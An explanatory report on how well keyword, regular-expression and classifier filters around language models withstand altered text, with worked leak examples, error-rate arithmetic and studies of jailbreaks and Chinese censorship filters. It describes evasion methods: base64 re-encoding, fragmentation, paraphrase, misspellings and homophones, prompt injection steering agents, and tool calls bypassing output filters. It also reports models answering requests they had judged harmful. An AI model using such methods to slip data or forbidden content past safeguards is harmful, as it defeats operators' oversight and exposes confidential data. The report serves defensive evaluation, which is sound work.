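# How well string, pattern and classifier filters on language models withstand altered text, compared with destination and data-classification controls

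## Where filters sit around a language model and how their errors are counted

A filter on a language model is a component outside the model that reads its input or output and lets the text pass, blocks it or changes it. Companies that run chat services use filters to block material they forbid, such as help with making weapons. Companies whose staff use those services also want filters to stop confidential data from leaving. A string filter looks for exact words or phrases from a list. A pattern filter looks for a form, such as sixteen digits that could make up a payment card number. A classifier filter is a trained model that scores how strongly a text matches a forbidden category and blocks it above some threshold. All three depend on how the text is written, and the same content can be written in many ways, so organisations also use controls that depend less on wording, such as restricting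 where data may go or attaching a sensitivity label to it.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines a filter in terms of *P*, the set of all strings that the operator permits. The filter is a function that returns a string unchanged if it belongs to *P*, and otherwise returns a different string from *P*, typically a refusal. Deciding which strings belong to *P* is difficult because operators mostly care about what a text means, while a program needs a test it can run on characters.

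### One request through a chat service

Suppose an employee pastes a client note into a chat service and asks for a summary. The note contains the line "Project Heron, card 4111 1111 1111 1111", and the employer wants to keep both the project name and the card number confidential. The project is invented, and the number is a standard test number that has the format of a real card number but is not linked to any account.

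The input filter reads the request before the model does. If it recognises the record, it can refuse the request, mask the digits and pass on the rest, or send the request somewhere safer. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and most of the queries they block may get an answer from the company's next-most-capable model instead.

If the input filter finds nothing, the model starts to write. It produces its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an output filter checks them on their way to the user. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the reply through a set of classification models. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives two reasons why screening the input alone would leave gaps. A request that looks acceptable by itself may still draw out a harmful answer, as when a conversation escalates slowly over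 many turns. The model may also read text that didn't come from the user, because searching the web or opening files brings in pages and documents that may contain planted instructions.

Most chat services show the reply while the model is still writing it, which complicates output filtering. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two settings for Amazon's Bedrock service. In synchronous mode, the filter holds back each chunk of the reply until it has scanned it, which adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, the user gets each chunk immediately while the scan runs in the background, and the filter blocks only what comes after the offending part. With the Heron record, a filter that looks for sixteen digits cannot match before the sixteenth arrives, and in asynchronous mode most of the number may already be on the screen by then. In *PLLuM* (2025), the filter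 for the Polish language models holds streamed tokens until the end of a sentence, checks the sentence and then forwards it.

Lenin and colleagues count two errors specific to streaming, which are stopping a reply early when it would have stayed harmless and stopping it after the user has already seen the harmful part. Late stopping can also come from engineering faults. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters for Claude that score the reply at every token, and found that a deployment mistake had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged a reply.

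The input and output filters can also be combined. If a request sets up a code in which "food flavorings" stands for chemical reagents, an output filter that reads only the reply has little evidence of what the reply really means. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two filters with one classifier that reads the reply together with the request.

### Why the model's own refusals are not enough

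Developers train language models to decline dangerous requests, but prompts called jailbreaks can get a model to ignore that training. Sharma and colleagues assembled jailbreak attempts on chemical-weapons questions and kept only those that drew a harmful answer from a model without safety training. On attempts that used techniques absent from the filters' training data, Claude's trained refusals alone blocked 14%. Adding an input filter and an output filter raised this to 95%. The 14% is a poor guide to how the model treats a plainly worded harmful request, since the test set consisted of attempts to get around its refusals, but operators want a second barrier against such attempts.

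Confidential data is another reason to put a filter outside the model. Developers haven't trained their models to withhold information about Project Heron, because they don't know about the project. The employer can add an instruction to the system prompt, the text that an operator places before every conversation, but this works only if the model follows it. A filter outside the model can keep the name on a list that users can't change by writing to the model.

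Filters are also quicker to repair than models. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way round the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier within weeks that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging work more often. Anthropic describes its safeguards as defence in depth, meaning that an attacker has to beat several imperfect layers together. It lists classifiers, trained refusals, access controls and offline monitoring among these layers.

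### Three ways to alter the record

Re-encoding means rewriting a text in other characters so that the original can be recovered exactly. In base64, a common scheme for writing any data in plain letters and digits, the Heron record becomes "UHJvamVjdCBIZXJvbiwgY2FyZCA0MTExIDExMTEgMTExMSAxMTEx". The word "Heron" and the sixteen digits no longer appear, but any base64 decoder recovers both.

Fragmentation splits content into pieces that are each harmless or unrecognisable on their own. One message might contain "Project Heron, card 4111 1111" and a later one "1111 1111". Neither contains a complete card number, but a filter that lists the project's name would still flag the first.

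Paraphrase, including translation and euphemism, expresses the same content in other words. For example, "the wading-bird project pays with a card whose number is a four and then fifteen ones" contains no listed word and no digits. A reader can recover the exact card number but has to guess the project's name.

### False negatives, false positives and rare leaks

A filter can make two kinds of error. Its false negative rate is the share of forbidden texts it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of permitted texts it blocks. The rates have different denominators, which matters a lot when leaks are rare.

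Suppose a company's staff send 1,000,000 messages to a chat service, and 100 of them contain a real leak. A filter that misses 20% of leaks and flags 1% of harmless messages would catch 80 leaks and raise 9,999 false alerts. About one in 126 of the 10,079 alerts would be real, and a reviewer spending two minutes on each would need about 336 hours to find the 80 leaks. A filter that caught all 100 leaks would still raise 9,999 false alerts if it flagged harmless messages at the same rate, so only a lower false positive rate would much increase the share of alerts that are real.

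Published rates for Anthropic's filters vary widely. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to outside testers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Their later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and the system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of traffic. These filters target weapons-related content, not leaks. The figures are shares of all traffic, but they can stand in for false positive rates because nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless. The table applies these rates to the example and keeps the number of caught leaks at 80.

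| False positive rate | Where the rate comes from | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | Prototype, Sharma and colleagues | 439,956 | 0.02% |
| 1% | Invented example | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.38% | Later version, Sharma and colleagues | about 3,800 | 2% |
| 0.05% | Cunningham and colleagues | about 500 | 14% |

Keeping the 80 fixed makes the lower rows look slightly better than they should. For any one classifier, raising the threshold cuts false positives but lets more forbidden text through, so an operator has to choose which error to accept more of. Anthropic accepted more false positives when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, while a blocked user would only be diverted to a weaker model for an answer (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Two months later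 a retrained classifier cut those diversions by about 85%, so a better classifier can ease the trade-off.

A filter can also tolerate more false alarms if a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In one design by Cunningham and colleagues, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes roughly 10% of it to a larger, more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. A false positive rate near 10% would be intolerable if each flag meant a refusal, but here a false positive from the first classifier uses only some extra computing time.

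False negatives are harder to count than false positives. A reviewer can check the alerts to see which were mistaken, but a missed leak raises no alert, so the operator has to estimate the false-negative rate by running the filter on texts known to be forbidden. The estimate depends on who wrote those texts. A filter that misses 20% of records pasted in unaltered may miss nearly all of the same records when they are encoded in base64.

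### Who the filter faces

A careless employee pastes the Heron note because it is the quickest way to get a summary. The employee is not trying to evade the filter, so the text arrives unaltered. A string filter with "Project Heron" on its list, or a pattern filter for card numbers, handles this case well.

A curious user who just wants to see what happens tries a few rewordings, perhaps a trick from a web forum, and then loses interest. Effort is mostly what stops such users, so whether they get past a filter depends largely on whether someone has already published a method that works. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks reflects this by separately scoring how easily a person can obtain a technique and how much work and skill it takes to use.

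A determined attacker notices which attempts fail, changes the text and tries again, often using a program. The list that worked well against the careless employee fails here because the attacker can ask the model to write the record in base64 or describe it in other words, and needs only one version to get through.

An AI agent, a model that can act through tools such as a mail account, can work against a filter even when its user is honest. In a technique known as prompt injection, someone else plants an instruction in a web page or document that the agent reads, and the agent follows it. The agent can re-encode a record as easily as it can copy it, with no skill needed from the user. The data may also leave by a route that the output filter does not cover. HaloGuard 2.0, for example, checks the text of replies, but Lenin and colleagues put tool calls outside its scope.

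### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed set of altered texts past the filter and counts how many get through. In an adaptive test, the tester changes the texts in response to what the filter does. A static test is appropriate for the careless employee, who does not change the text in response to the filter, provided the test texts resemble what employees really paste. It does not measure how well the filter stops someone who can retry with altered text.

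If a filter stops 99% of altered texts and each attempt is independent of the others, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one through. With 500 attempts, the chance is over 99%. Independence is a crude assumption, because a filter that blocks every attempt for the same sound reason will keep blocking them, while an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than calculated.

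Experiments mostly support the pessimistic view. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks tuned to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Four of the defences were classifier filters, and the success rate was above 90% against three of them and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. The automated attacker saw the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which few real attackers can do. But people did at least as well. In a competition with over 500 participants, human testers produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters. Nasr and colleagues still see some use for filters against unsophisticated attackers.

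The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest static and adaptive attacks against each of several agent defences, using attackers who could observe only the agent's actions. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

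A filter's test results also depend on how long the tester persists. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) used a program to try to extract three secrets from a system prompt. The program made ten attempts a round, and each round built on the attempts that had come closest. One defence, an input filter that combined patterns with a classifier, leaked only fragments in a 25-round trial but failed badly at round 39 of a longer one.

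In the same experiment, however, Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks when an output filter blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. This shows that persuading the model cannot get a verbatim secret past a string filter. But they also counted leaks by searching replies for verbatim text, so the count could miss the same leaks as the filter. For example, a reply that gave a secret in base64 could have passed the filter and gone uncounted.

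An adaptive result is more informative if it states how much effort success took, since a patient enough attacker may always find something. Cunningham and colleagues report serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts by paid testers. Their older pair of filters had 13 in 695,000 attempts, and the single classifier that reads both prompt and response had 2 in 226,000. With so few events, the ratio between the two rates is rough. For the final system, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, over some 1,700 hours of testing. That is far stronger evidence than a static score, but it applies only to those testers and the time they had. The paid testers found no method for getting an intermediate version of the system to answer every target question in full detail, but experts outside the programme did, with hard work and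 automated tools.

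## String and pattern filters

For the Heron record, the employer might put "Project Heron" on a string filter's list. The vendor help page *Denied words* describes a filter that ignores capitals and punctuation, so "crypto" on the list catches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!". It matches only whole words, so it lets "cryptography" through. If the employer listed just "heron", whole-word matching would miss "herons". Partial matching would catch the plural, but it would also stop a question about the Acheron, a river in Greek myth. TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* lets the customer choose whether to ignore capitals and whether to match only whole words, and it does both by default.

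The large cloud providers offer similar filters. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a word filter that looks for exact matches in prompts and replies and holds up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each. An entry can hold "Project Heron" but not a sentence from the client note. AWS also maintains a ready-made list of profanities. Microsoft allows up to 10,000 terms per list and 1,000 characters per term. Catching copied sentences usually takes a filter that compares runs of several words with a protected text.

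A keyword combination matches only if all its words appear, in any order and at any distance apart. An employer could pair "heron" with "card" to catch "the card we use for the Heron account", which doesn't contain the phrase "Project Heron". The pair also causes fewer false positives than "heron" alone, since most messages about herons don't mention cards.

Programmers usually write a pattern filter's rule as a regular expression, a compact notation in which `[0-9]{4}` stands for any four digits. A simple expression for sixteen-digit card numbers is

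`[0-9]{4}([ -]?[0-9]{4}){3}`

which means four digits, followed three times by an optional space or hyphen and four more digits. It matches "4111 1111 1111 1111", the same number with hyphens, and the same number with no breaks at all. It doesn't match the number with full stops between the groups, because whoever wrote the expression didn't allow for full stops. It does match the first sixteen digits of a twenty-digit number, which is probably not a card number. Authors often prevent this with lookaround, a feature that sets a condition on the neighbouring characters, but the custom patterns in AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* don't support it.

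### The check digit

A sixteen-digit string might be a card number, an order number or a parcel tracking number. To reduce false matches, some filters add the Luhn check, an arithmetic test that almost every card number passes because the issuer chooses the last digit to satisfy it. Agentgateway, software that relays requests to language models, masks or rejects a card number only if it passes this check.

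The check doubles every second digit, moving left from the second-to-last. If doubling gives a two-digit result, the check adds its digits together, so 12 counts as 3. The number passes if everything adds up to a multiple of 10.

When the Luhn check is applied to 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the ones, which give 8 + 7 × 2 = 22. The other eight ones bring the total to 30, and the number passes because 30 is a multiple of 10. If the last digit were a 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

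Card issuers use the Luhn check to catch typing mistakes. It detects any error in a single digit and, according to the University of New Brunswick's *Secrets of the LUHN-10 Algorithm*, 88 of the 90 possible swaps of two different neighbouring digits. It is less effective at picking card numbers out of ordinary text, because one in ten random sixteen-digit strings passes. Whatever the first fifteen digits are, exactly one of the ten possible final digits brings the total to a multiple of 10.

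Suppose a delivery firm's staff paste 5,000 effectively random sixteen-digit tracking numbers into a chat service. The regular expression alone would flag all 5,000, and adding the Luhn check would reduce that to about 500. If the firm cared only about Visa cards, it could also require the first digit to be 4, which would reduce the total to about 50.

The check can't exclude other numbers that follow the same rule. One is the IMEI number that identifies a mobile phone, which has fifteen digits, like an American Express card number. A filter that treats any fifteen digits with a valid check digit as a card number will flag every correctly written IMEI. Canadian companies may have similar trouble filtering for social insurance numbers, because the nine-digit tax registration number that merchants print on receipts uses the same check.

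### Speed, predictability and clear reasons

String and pattern filters are cheap to run. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists word filters and regular expressions as free. In the company's European cloud, checking a million messages of up to 1,000 characters each would cost about €172 with the model-based detector for personal data and €259 with the filter for harmful content. Prices are only indirect evidence of running costs, but searching text for listed words is an old and easy task for a computer.

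The decisions are also predictable, because the same text always gets the same result and anyone who has the list can work out that result beforehand. The employer can test a new entry on last month's messages before switching it on. A new term on a Microsoft block list takes effect after about five minutes, whereas Anthropic needed weeks to train its new classifier for Fable 5.

When a string or pattern filter blocks something, the operator can find out exactly why. If a Microsoft block list stops a prompt, the error message identifies the list that matched. An administrator can then look up the entry and delete it if it was a mistake. The decisions of AWS's model-based detector are harder to check, because it classifies a string of digits partly by the words around it and works less well on short phrases. Bifrost's *Custom Regex* calls its patterns for personal data "fast and transparent",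 but warns that they don't classify text by its meaning.

These strengths don't help with text that the filter never reads. AWS's sensitive information filters, including the custom patterns, don't check text that a model writes into a tool call. If an agent passed the Heron card number to a tool that saves files, the filter would neither block nor mask it. If the company has turned on request logging, the log also keeps the original card number, even when the filter has masked the copy that went to the model.

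### Both errors on the Heron record

The table shows the results of applying three filters to seven short texts. The phrase filter looks for "Project Heron", the combination filter requires both "heron" and "card", and the pattern filter uses the regular expression above with the Luhn check. The phrase and combination filters ignore capitalization and match whole words.

| Text | Confidential? | Phrase | Combination | Pattern |
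|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Heron, card 4111 1111 1111 1111 | Yes | Match | Match | Match |
| The bird charity's Project Heron needs volunteers | No | Match | – | – |
| I want a birthday card with a heron on it | No | – | Match | – |
| Parcel 9205 5000 0000 0003 is late | No | – | – | Match |
| Project Herron, card 4111 1111 1111 1111 | Yes | – | – | Match |
| Project Heron, card 4111.1111.1111.1111 | Yes | Match | Match | – |
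| Project Herron, card 4111 1111 1111 1112, last digit one too high | Yes | – | – | – |

Every filter has at least one false positive. Together, the three filters would catch every confidential text except the last, but they would also block all three harmless ones. The last text gets past all three because it has one extra letter and one changed digit, yet a reader can still recover the whole record. Agentgateway's card filter wouldn't log the changed number, because it takes no action on a number that fails the Luhn check.

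Better patterns would fix some of these errors. The employer could write the pattern to allow full stops between the digits, or convert the text to a standard form before matching. Comparing the digits with the company's own card records would prevent the false match on the parcel number. But no pattern can prevent false positives when the harmless text is identical to the forbidden text. PayPal's *Testing* lists the Heron card number among its test values, so a developer who asks for help with payment code may well paste the same sixteen digits that the employer wants to protect.

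### Names that ChatGPT could not write

In November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off the conversation whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output and listed five other names with the same effect. The names caused no trouble for developers using OpenAI's API, so the filter was part of the ChatGPT service rather than the model.

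404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the error appeared even when a user typed the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. An exact match on the prompt would have missed the reversed name, so the filter probably caught the normal spelling in the reply. The indirect question therefore didn't get the listed string past the output filter.

The oldest entry on the list seems to have been Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood had been in prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. A string filter can't distinguish false statements about a person from true ones, but it can block the name, and with it everything ChatGPT might say about anyone who has that name. Ars Technica thinks the other names were added after similar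 complaints, but OpenAI didn't confirm this. In a press report held by the AI Incident Database, a spokesman said only that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and soon lifted the block. Until then, every reply blocked for mentioning any David Mayer was a false positive. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student of that name.

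Outsiders could also set off the filter on purpose. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint letters in a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture, and a user might not have known why. Ars Technica points out that a website owner might be able to keep ChatGPT from processing a page by putting one of the names in the text.

### Five Chinese chat services

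Chinese regulations forbid AI services from generating content that may harm national security or that other laws prohibit. Training a model to refuse can't guarantee compliance, so providers add filters. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) examined the filters of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen.

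The researchers and three experts on Chinese information controls wrote 80 questions on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Each question was written in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 queries. From 9 to 16 March 2025, a program sent every query to every service five times, in a new conversation each time, for a total of 6,000 tests. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the services so that they could compare what a server sent with what the page displayed, and distinguish a filter's block from a refusal that the model wrote.

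Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 queries at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. These figures aren't error rates, because nobody outside the companies knows which queries each one meant to block. An answered query may be one the filter missed or one the company permits. The study also can't show how often the filters block harmless questions, because the researchers chose all 80 questions for their sensitivity.

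Blocking at the input stage hardly varied between runs. Qwen, for example, blocked the same 33 queries in all five runs, and DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao were just as consistent. Baidu-Chat blocked only once at this stage, but it often blocked queries a moment later, after announcing a web search and before sending any results.

Which questions were blocked varied more with language than between runs. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese characters, but a largely different set in English. In English, Qwen blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty that it mostly answered in full in Chinese. A filter based on meaning would presumably treat the versions more alike, whereas a word list has to cover each language separately.

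Output blocking was much less regular. Of the 349 queries with at least one output block, counting the same query on two services as two, only 29 had one in all five runs. This variation need not come from the filters, because the model writes a new answer each time and a forbidden word may appear in one answer but not the next. DeepSeek blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of five runs in each language, and almost any answer to that question will contain the name Xi Jinping. A predictable filter can therefore give an operator unpredictable results when applied to a model's output.

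All five services also blocked output late, after sending part or all of the answer to the user's machine. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the withdrawn answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones. Baidu-Chat sent the full answer and then hid most of it on the page. The text was sometimes briefly visible on the screen, and anyone who inspected the traffic could read it. When DeepSeek, Kimi or Baidu-Chat blocked output after a web search, the search links had already arrived too. In slides on the study, Ablove and colleagues caution that these leaks may not last.

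Much of this looks like keyword filtering. The researchers broke the input-blocked queries into their key terms and found that every query contained a keyword combination that triggered the filter on its own. Earlier research had found that keyword combinations could trigger censorship on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. China's standard for generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025, calls for a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, according to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions. An earlier version of the requirements, translated by the Georgetown research centre CSET, also has a section on keyword libraries.

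The study can't determine whether a service uses a list, a classifier or both, though, because the researchers saw only the services' inputs and outputs. Like a list, a classifier might block a sensitive phrase that stands alone, and it would give the same result for the same text every time. The results also describe the services as they were in early 2025, and all five have changed since then.

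The researchers then tried to get the blocked queries through by altering the trigger words, trying again whenever an attempt failed. Small spelling changes, Chinese words that sound alike, or substitute words eventually passed the filters for all 41 queries with an input block and all 197 with an output block. To pass an output filter, the altered words had to appear in the model's answer, and the models followed instructions to write them.

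This was an adaptive test, so the perfect score means every query had a version that passed. It doesn't measure how likely a user's first attempt is to work. But the changes were simple enough for a person to find by hand, and the models still understood the questions.

An operator can add the altered spellings to the list, which stops people who copy a known trick. But each addition also causes false positives. If the employer lists "Herron" to catch the misspelled project name, the filter will also block messages about anyone with the surname Herron.

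## Classifier filters

Unlike a string filter, a classifier filter scores the text as a whole, so it could in principle pass "Ms Herron is off sick" and block "Project Herron, card 4111 1111 1111 1111". It learns the difference from examples its developers have labelled forbidden or permitted.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier first converts the text into numbers. In the simplest design, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a raw score *z*, which may be positive or negative. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts *z* to a score between 0 and 1, so a raw score of 2 becomes about 0.88. The filter would block this text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until forbidden examples score close to 1 and permitted ones close to 0.

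Classifier scores tend to be too high for real traffic, because training data usually contains far more forbidden text. Of the real texts that score 0.88, for example, fewer than 88% are likely to be forbidden. Operators therefore choose the threshold by experiment. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output filters and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives, such as 5% of single-message requests from a public collection of real conversations.

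Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, instead weighted each kind of error and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. Their filters are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A false alarm counted ten times as much as a missed attack if it was on ordinary traffic, but less than half as much if it was on a harmless question about security.

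Changing a classifier's threshold to miss fewer attacks makes it refuse more harmless prompts, and vice versa, so two classifiers are comparable only if they have the same rate of one of these errors. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares a simple jailbreak detector with two more complex ones, which let fewer attacks succeed but also refused more harmless prompts. When the thresholds were reset so that all three refused 15.56% of the harmless prompts, 3.31% of attacks succeeded against the simple detector and 2.84% and 3.01% against the complex ones.

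### Inside a guard model

A guard model is a language model trained further to classify text. Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) was an early example. For each check, a program fills in a template with a policy that describes the forbidden categories, then the conversation, and then a request for a verdict. Given this input, the guard model, like any language model, assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score for how well that token would fit next.

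Only two of those scores matter for the decision. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 and blocked a prompt if the token "unsafe" scored higher than "safe". If "unsafe" scores 3.2 and "safe" scores 1.2, the logistic function converts the difference of 2 into a probability of 0.88 for "unsafe" over "safe". Blocking whenever "unsafe" scores higher is the same as setting a probability threshold of 0.5, and an operator who wants fewer false positives can raise the threshold. The input filter of Sharma and colleagues works in much the same way. Its template ends with "The dialog was", and the model's next word gives the verdict.

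Since the policy is written in ordinary language, an employer could add a line that forbids messages about Project Heron, but the guard may not apply it well. *GSPR* (2025) warns that guards trained on a fixed set of categories may misinterpret an unfamiliar policy, such as a school's rules on academic integrity. Further training helps. Llama Guard's developers adapted it to another dataset's policy this way, with less data than training a new guard from scratch would have required.

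Guard models can also fail because they are language models. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them and found that two sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses. A filter that only compares the scores of two tokens avoids this problem because the guard never writes a reply, but the verdict may still be wrong. In Young's tests of seven versions of the template, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while that of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B stayed within one percentage point.

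### Embedding classifiers

Another kind of classifier uses less compute and works on an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a classifier with only a few thousand weights can often separate one topic from another.

*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) describes an embedding classifier that sorts language models' refusals by type. It cost about half a cent per 1,000 texts, compared with about $10 for GPT-4o, and agreed with the majority of human labellers slightly more often than the best large model. Model size explains only part of the difference in cost, because GPT-4o also needed a prompt of about 4,000 tokens for each text. The embeddings came from a model with 7 billion parameters, about as many as a typical guard model has.

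The embedding summarises the whole text in one list of numbers, so it can lose details. Many classifiers average the numbers for all the tokens, and one line about Project Heron in a 300-page file would barely change the average. The classifier also doesn't use a written policy, so adding a rule means collecting new examples and retraining. It might well learn to recognise messages about payment cards in general, including the paraphrase about the wading-bird project, but distinguishing that project from the company's other projects would probably be harder. A guard model can use a description of the project in its policy and relate separate parts of a conversation, but it has to process the policy and the full text every time.

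### How Anthropic trained its 2025 classifiers

Sharma and colleagues started from a written list of forbidden and permitted categories, which they call a constitution. The version for chemical weapons forbids categories such as producing certain restricted chemicals, and permits others such as the chemistry of cooking and school laboratory procedures. The permitted list also includes harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as making a fake ID, so that the classifiers would learn to flag only chemical weapons.

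A language model not trained to refuse then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers made altered copies of these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. They also added harmless requests and replies from contractors to limit false alarms.

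They used this data to train two copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as an input filter and an output filter. The output filter learned to predict from each partial reply whether the complete reply would be harmful. In a test on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, 117 of the replies it stopped early already contained harmful information.

When the researchers left out the examples based on the permitted categories and kept only the general pool of harmless text, the classifiers caught far fewer jailbreaks. This is probably because the classifiers were worse at separating ordinary chemistry from weapons chemistry and needed stricter thresholds to keep false positives within the limits.

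The finished filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude's chat service, so the estimate is rough. The researchers estimated from Anthropic's prices that the filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Requests in their sample averaged about 19,300 tokens and replies about 600, so nearly all of the added cost came from reading requests a second time.

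### Accuracy on ordinary and unfamiliar text

When text is clearly worded, good guard models miss few harmful requests and flag few harmless ones. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested filters on 1,100 plainly harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, leaving out borderline cases. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. In the tests by Min and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. They ran it on encrypted text, but their encrypted filters made the same decision as the ordinary versions 99.7% of the time.

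A leak classifier with a false positive rate of 1.8% would raise about 18,300 false alerts among the million messages in the earlier example, which would still be a burden in a large company. Llama Guard 3 also let through an average of 38.7% of the jailbreak prompts across six kinds of attack.

Classifier filters do much worse on unfamiliar text. Young tested guards on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new, and every guard in the table did worse on the new ones.

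| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmless prompts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

Young suggests the guards may have seen some of the public prompts in training, but says the test can't prove it. The new prompts were also harder. Many hide their purpose behind a business or research setting, and it is debatable whether some should be blocked. In one, a person claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database, which a help desk might reasonably answer. Young recommends the two guards in the bottom rows for new attacks because their accuracy fell least. However,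 135 of the 145 new prompts were meant to be blocked, so a guard that flags many prompts, harmful or not, will score well on them, and these two did badly on harmless prompts.

Other tests give different estimates of how much overlap with training data matters. According to *GuardNet* (2026), a small detector with 184 million parameters had an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, of 1.0 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0 on 200 prompts it hadn't seen. But the unseen prompts were plain requests, and a detector trained to spot attack techniques may find nothing to flag in them. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a much smaller effect for another guard. Removing a category of test attacks that overlapped with its training data lowered the share it caught from 80.6% to 78.4%.

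### When the model understands more than the filter

A classifier generalises from the texts it was trained on. One classifier that Kramár and colleagues trained on short texts missed 87.88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. The same design missed 1.34% after training on long texts too, but training cost 22 times as much. A different design missed 3.03% without long training texts. It scored short stretches of text separately and kept the highest score, so harmless text could not dilute a harmful passage.

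More examples may not help if the classifier can't interpret the text. Operators want a filter to cost much less than the model it guards, so they usually choose a smaller model, which may be unable to interpret some text that the guarded model can. An attacker can exploit this by writing in a form that only the larger model can interpret. Cryptographers have proved, under certain assumptions, that some models have harmful prompts that no filter much weaker than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

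Limited understanding also causes false positives. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers generally had lower false positive rates when they caught the same share of jailbreaks.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) argued that detecting misuse takes general ability. They compared specialised filters with general-purpose models that they asked whether a request was harmful. GPT-4 caught at least 70% of plainly worded harmful requests in ten of eleven categories, while Llama Guard 4 caught between 43% and 87% depending on the category. The product LLM Guard caught none in nine categories. However, the general-purpose models sometimes answered requests they had judged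 harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered about 30% of the requests that it classified as harmful when asked separately, so a model can be useful as a filter even for requests to itself.

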